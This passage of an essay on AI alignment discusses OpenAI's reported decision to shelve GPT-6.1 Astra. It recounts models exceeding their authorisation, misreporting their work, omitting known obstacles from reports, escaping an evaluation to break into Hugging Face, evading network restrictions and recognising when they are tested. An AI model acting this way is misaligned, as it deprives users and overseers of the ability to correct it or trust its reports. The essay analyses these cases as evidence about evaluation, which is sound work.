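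Letting Ruth choose the target protects her better than it protects Daniel, who has to rely on the separate requirement that the system stay safe and cooperative. An adviser may also influence which target she chooses next, which again raises the question of timing. Positive alignment is best seen as a broader account of what to value, and it still needs rules for handling preferences that change and conflicts between people.

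### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

Developers use much narrower evidence to decide whether to release a model. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the *Wall Street Journal* the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its scope and authorisation, or on how it told users about its work. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that in tests the model sometimes carried on without asking permission, used outside tools when this was unsafe, and misreported what it had done.

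The model had improved in another respect. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that it was less prone to "model laziness", or stopping before a task is complete. Jain described a difficult balance between the two. When something blocks the authorised route, a persistent agent looks for another and may find one that nobody authorised. A reward for finished tasks would probably have favoured the new model, so OpenAI was not acting on reward alone. It treated scope and honest reporting as something like Duffey's limits, although Jain's talk of a trade-off suggests they were not absolute.

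A test of scope mainly serves agreement, in the narrow sense of following instructions and intentions. An agent that helps a fraudster without exceeding its authority would pass. The test also serves joint coherence indirectly, because users can more easily correct an agent that asks before going further and reports its work accurately. But it judges the agent's conduct and does not check whether the user understood the report. The alignment chapter of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), on the model before GPT-6.1, has headings for obeying restrictions, avoiding deception and behaving well in realistic work settings. No heading names a test of how users fare after months with the model.

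Results on scope also depend heavily on the situation. After its agents escaped a cybersecurity evaluation and broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, OpenAI built a test that gives a model a difficult or impossible task. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra 0%. Yet Mint notes that the UK AI Security Institute found GPT-6 Astra more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorised supply-chain attacks (tampering with software that other people rely on) in simulation. Even within a single test, a score of 0% does not prove that a model is safe, because the true rate could still be about 3% after 100 independent attempts with no violations.

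OpenAI also paused training of its most capable models around this time, after a different model got around its network restrictions. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI has since resumed training after cutting off the models' internet access. Cutting off access limits the damage a misaligned model can do, but does not make the model aligned by any of the three criteria.

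On 17 November OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and a lighter model, GPT-6.2 Sol. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section called "Blocker Deception". According to the card's summary, which the blogger thezvi quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, both models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations but were more likely to leave known obstacles out of their reports. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports that OpenAI is investigating the cause.

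So unreliable reporting, one of the two faults that held back GPT-6.1, was present in some form in the models OpenAI did release. This doesn't establish that OpenAI lowered its standard for release, because leaving an obstacle out of a report may be less serious than what GPT-6.1 did. It is still a defect in a joint system, because a user who doesn't know that a step failed can't correct it. GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognising when someone was evaluating it, which makes good results on such tests harder to trust.

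OpenAI's advice to developers comes closer to describing how a person and a model should work together. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Publishes Prompting Guidance For GPT-6.2 Astra* summarises suggested prompts that tell the model to make reasonable, reversible assumptions, state them and keep working. The model should stop if the scope changes substantially, something blocks it or the user has to decide, and it should check before doing anything irreversible. Under these rules, Ruth's adviser could reword a draft without asking but would need her approval to send it. An evaluator could test whether the rules help by having some people work with a model that has been given them and others with a model that hasn't, then asking both groups what the model had done and which of its mistakes they had caught.
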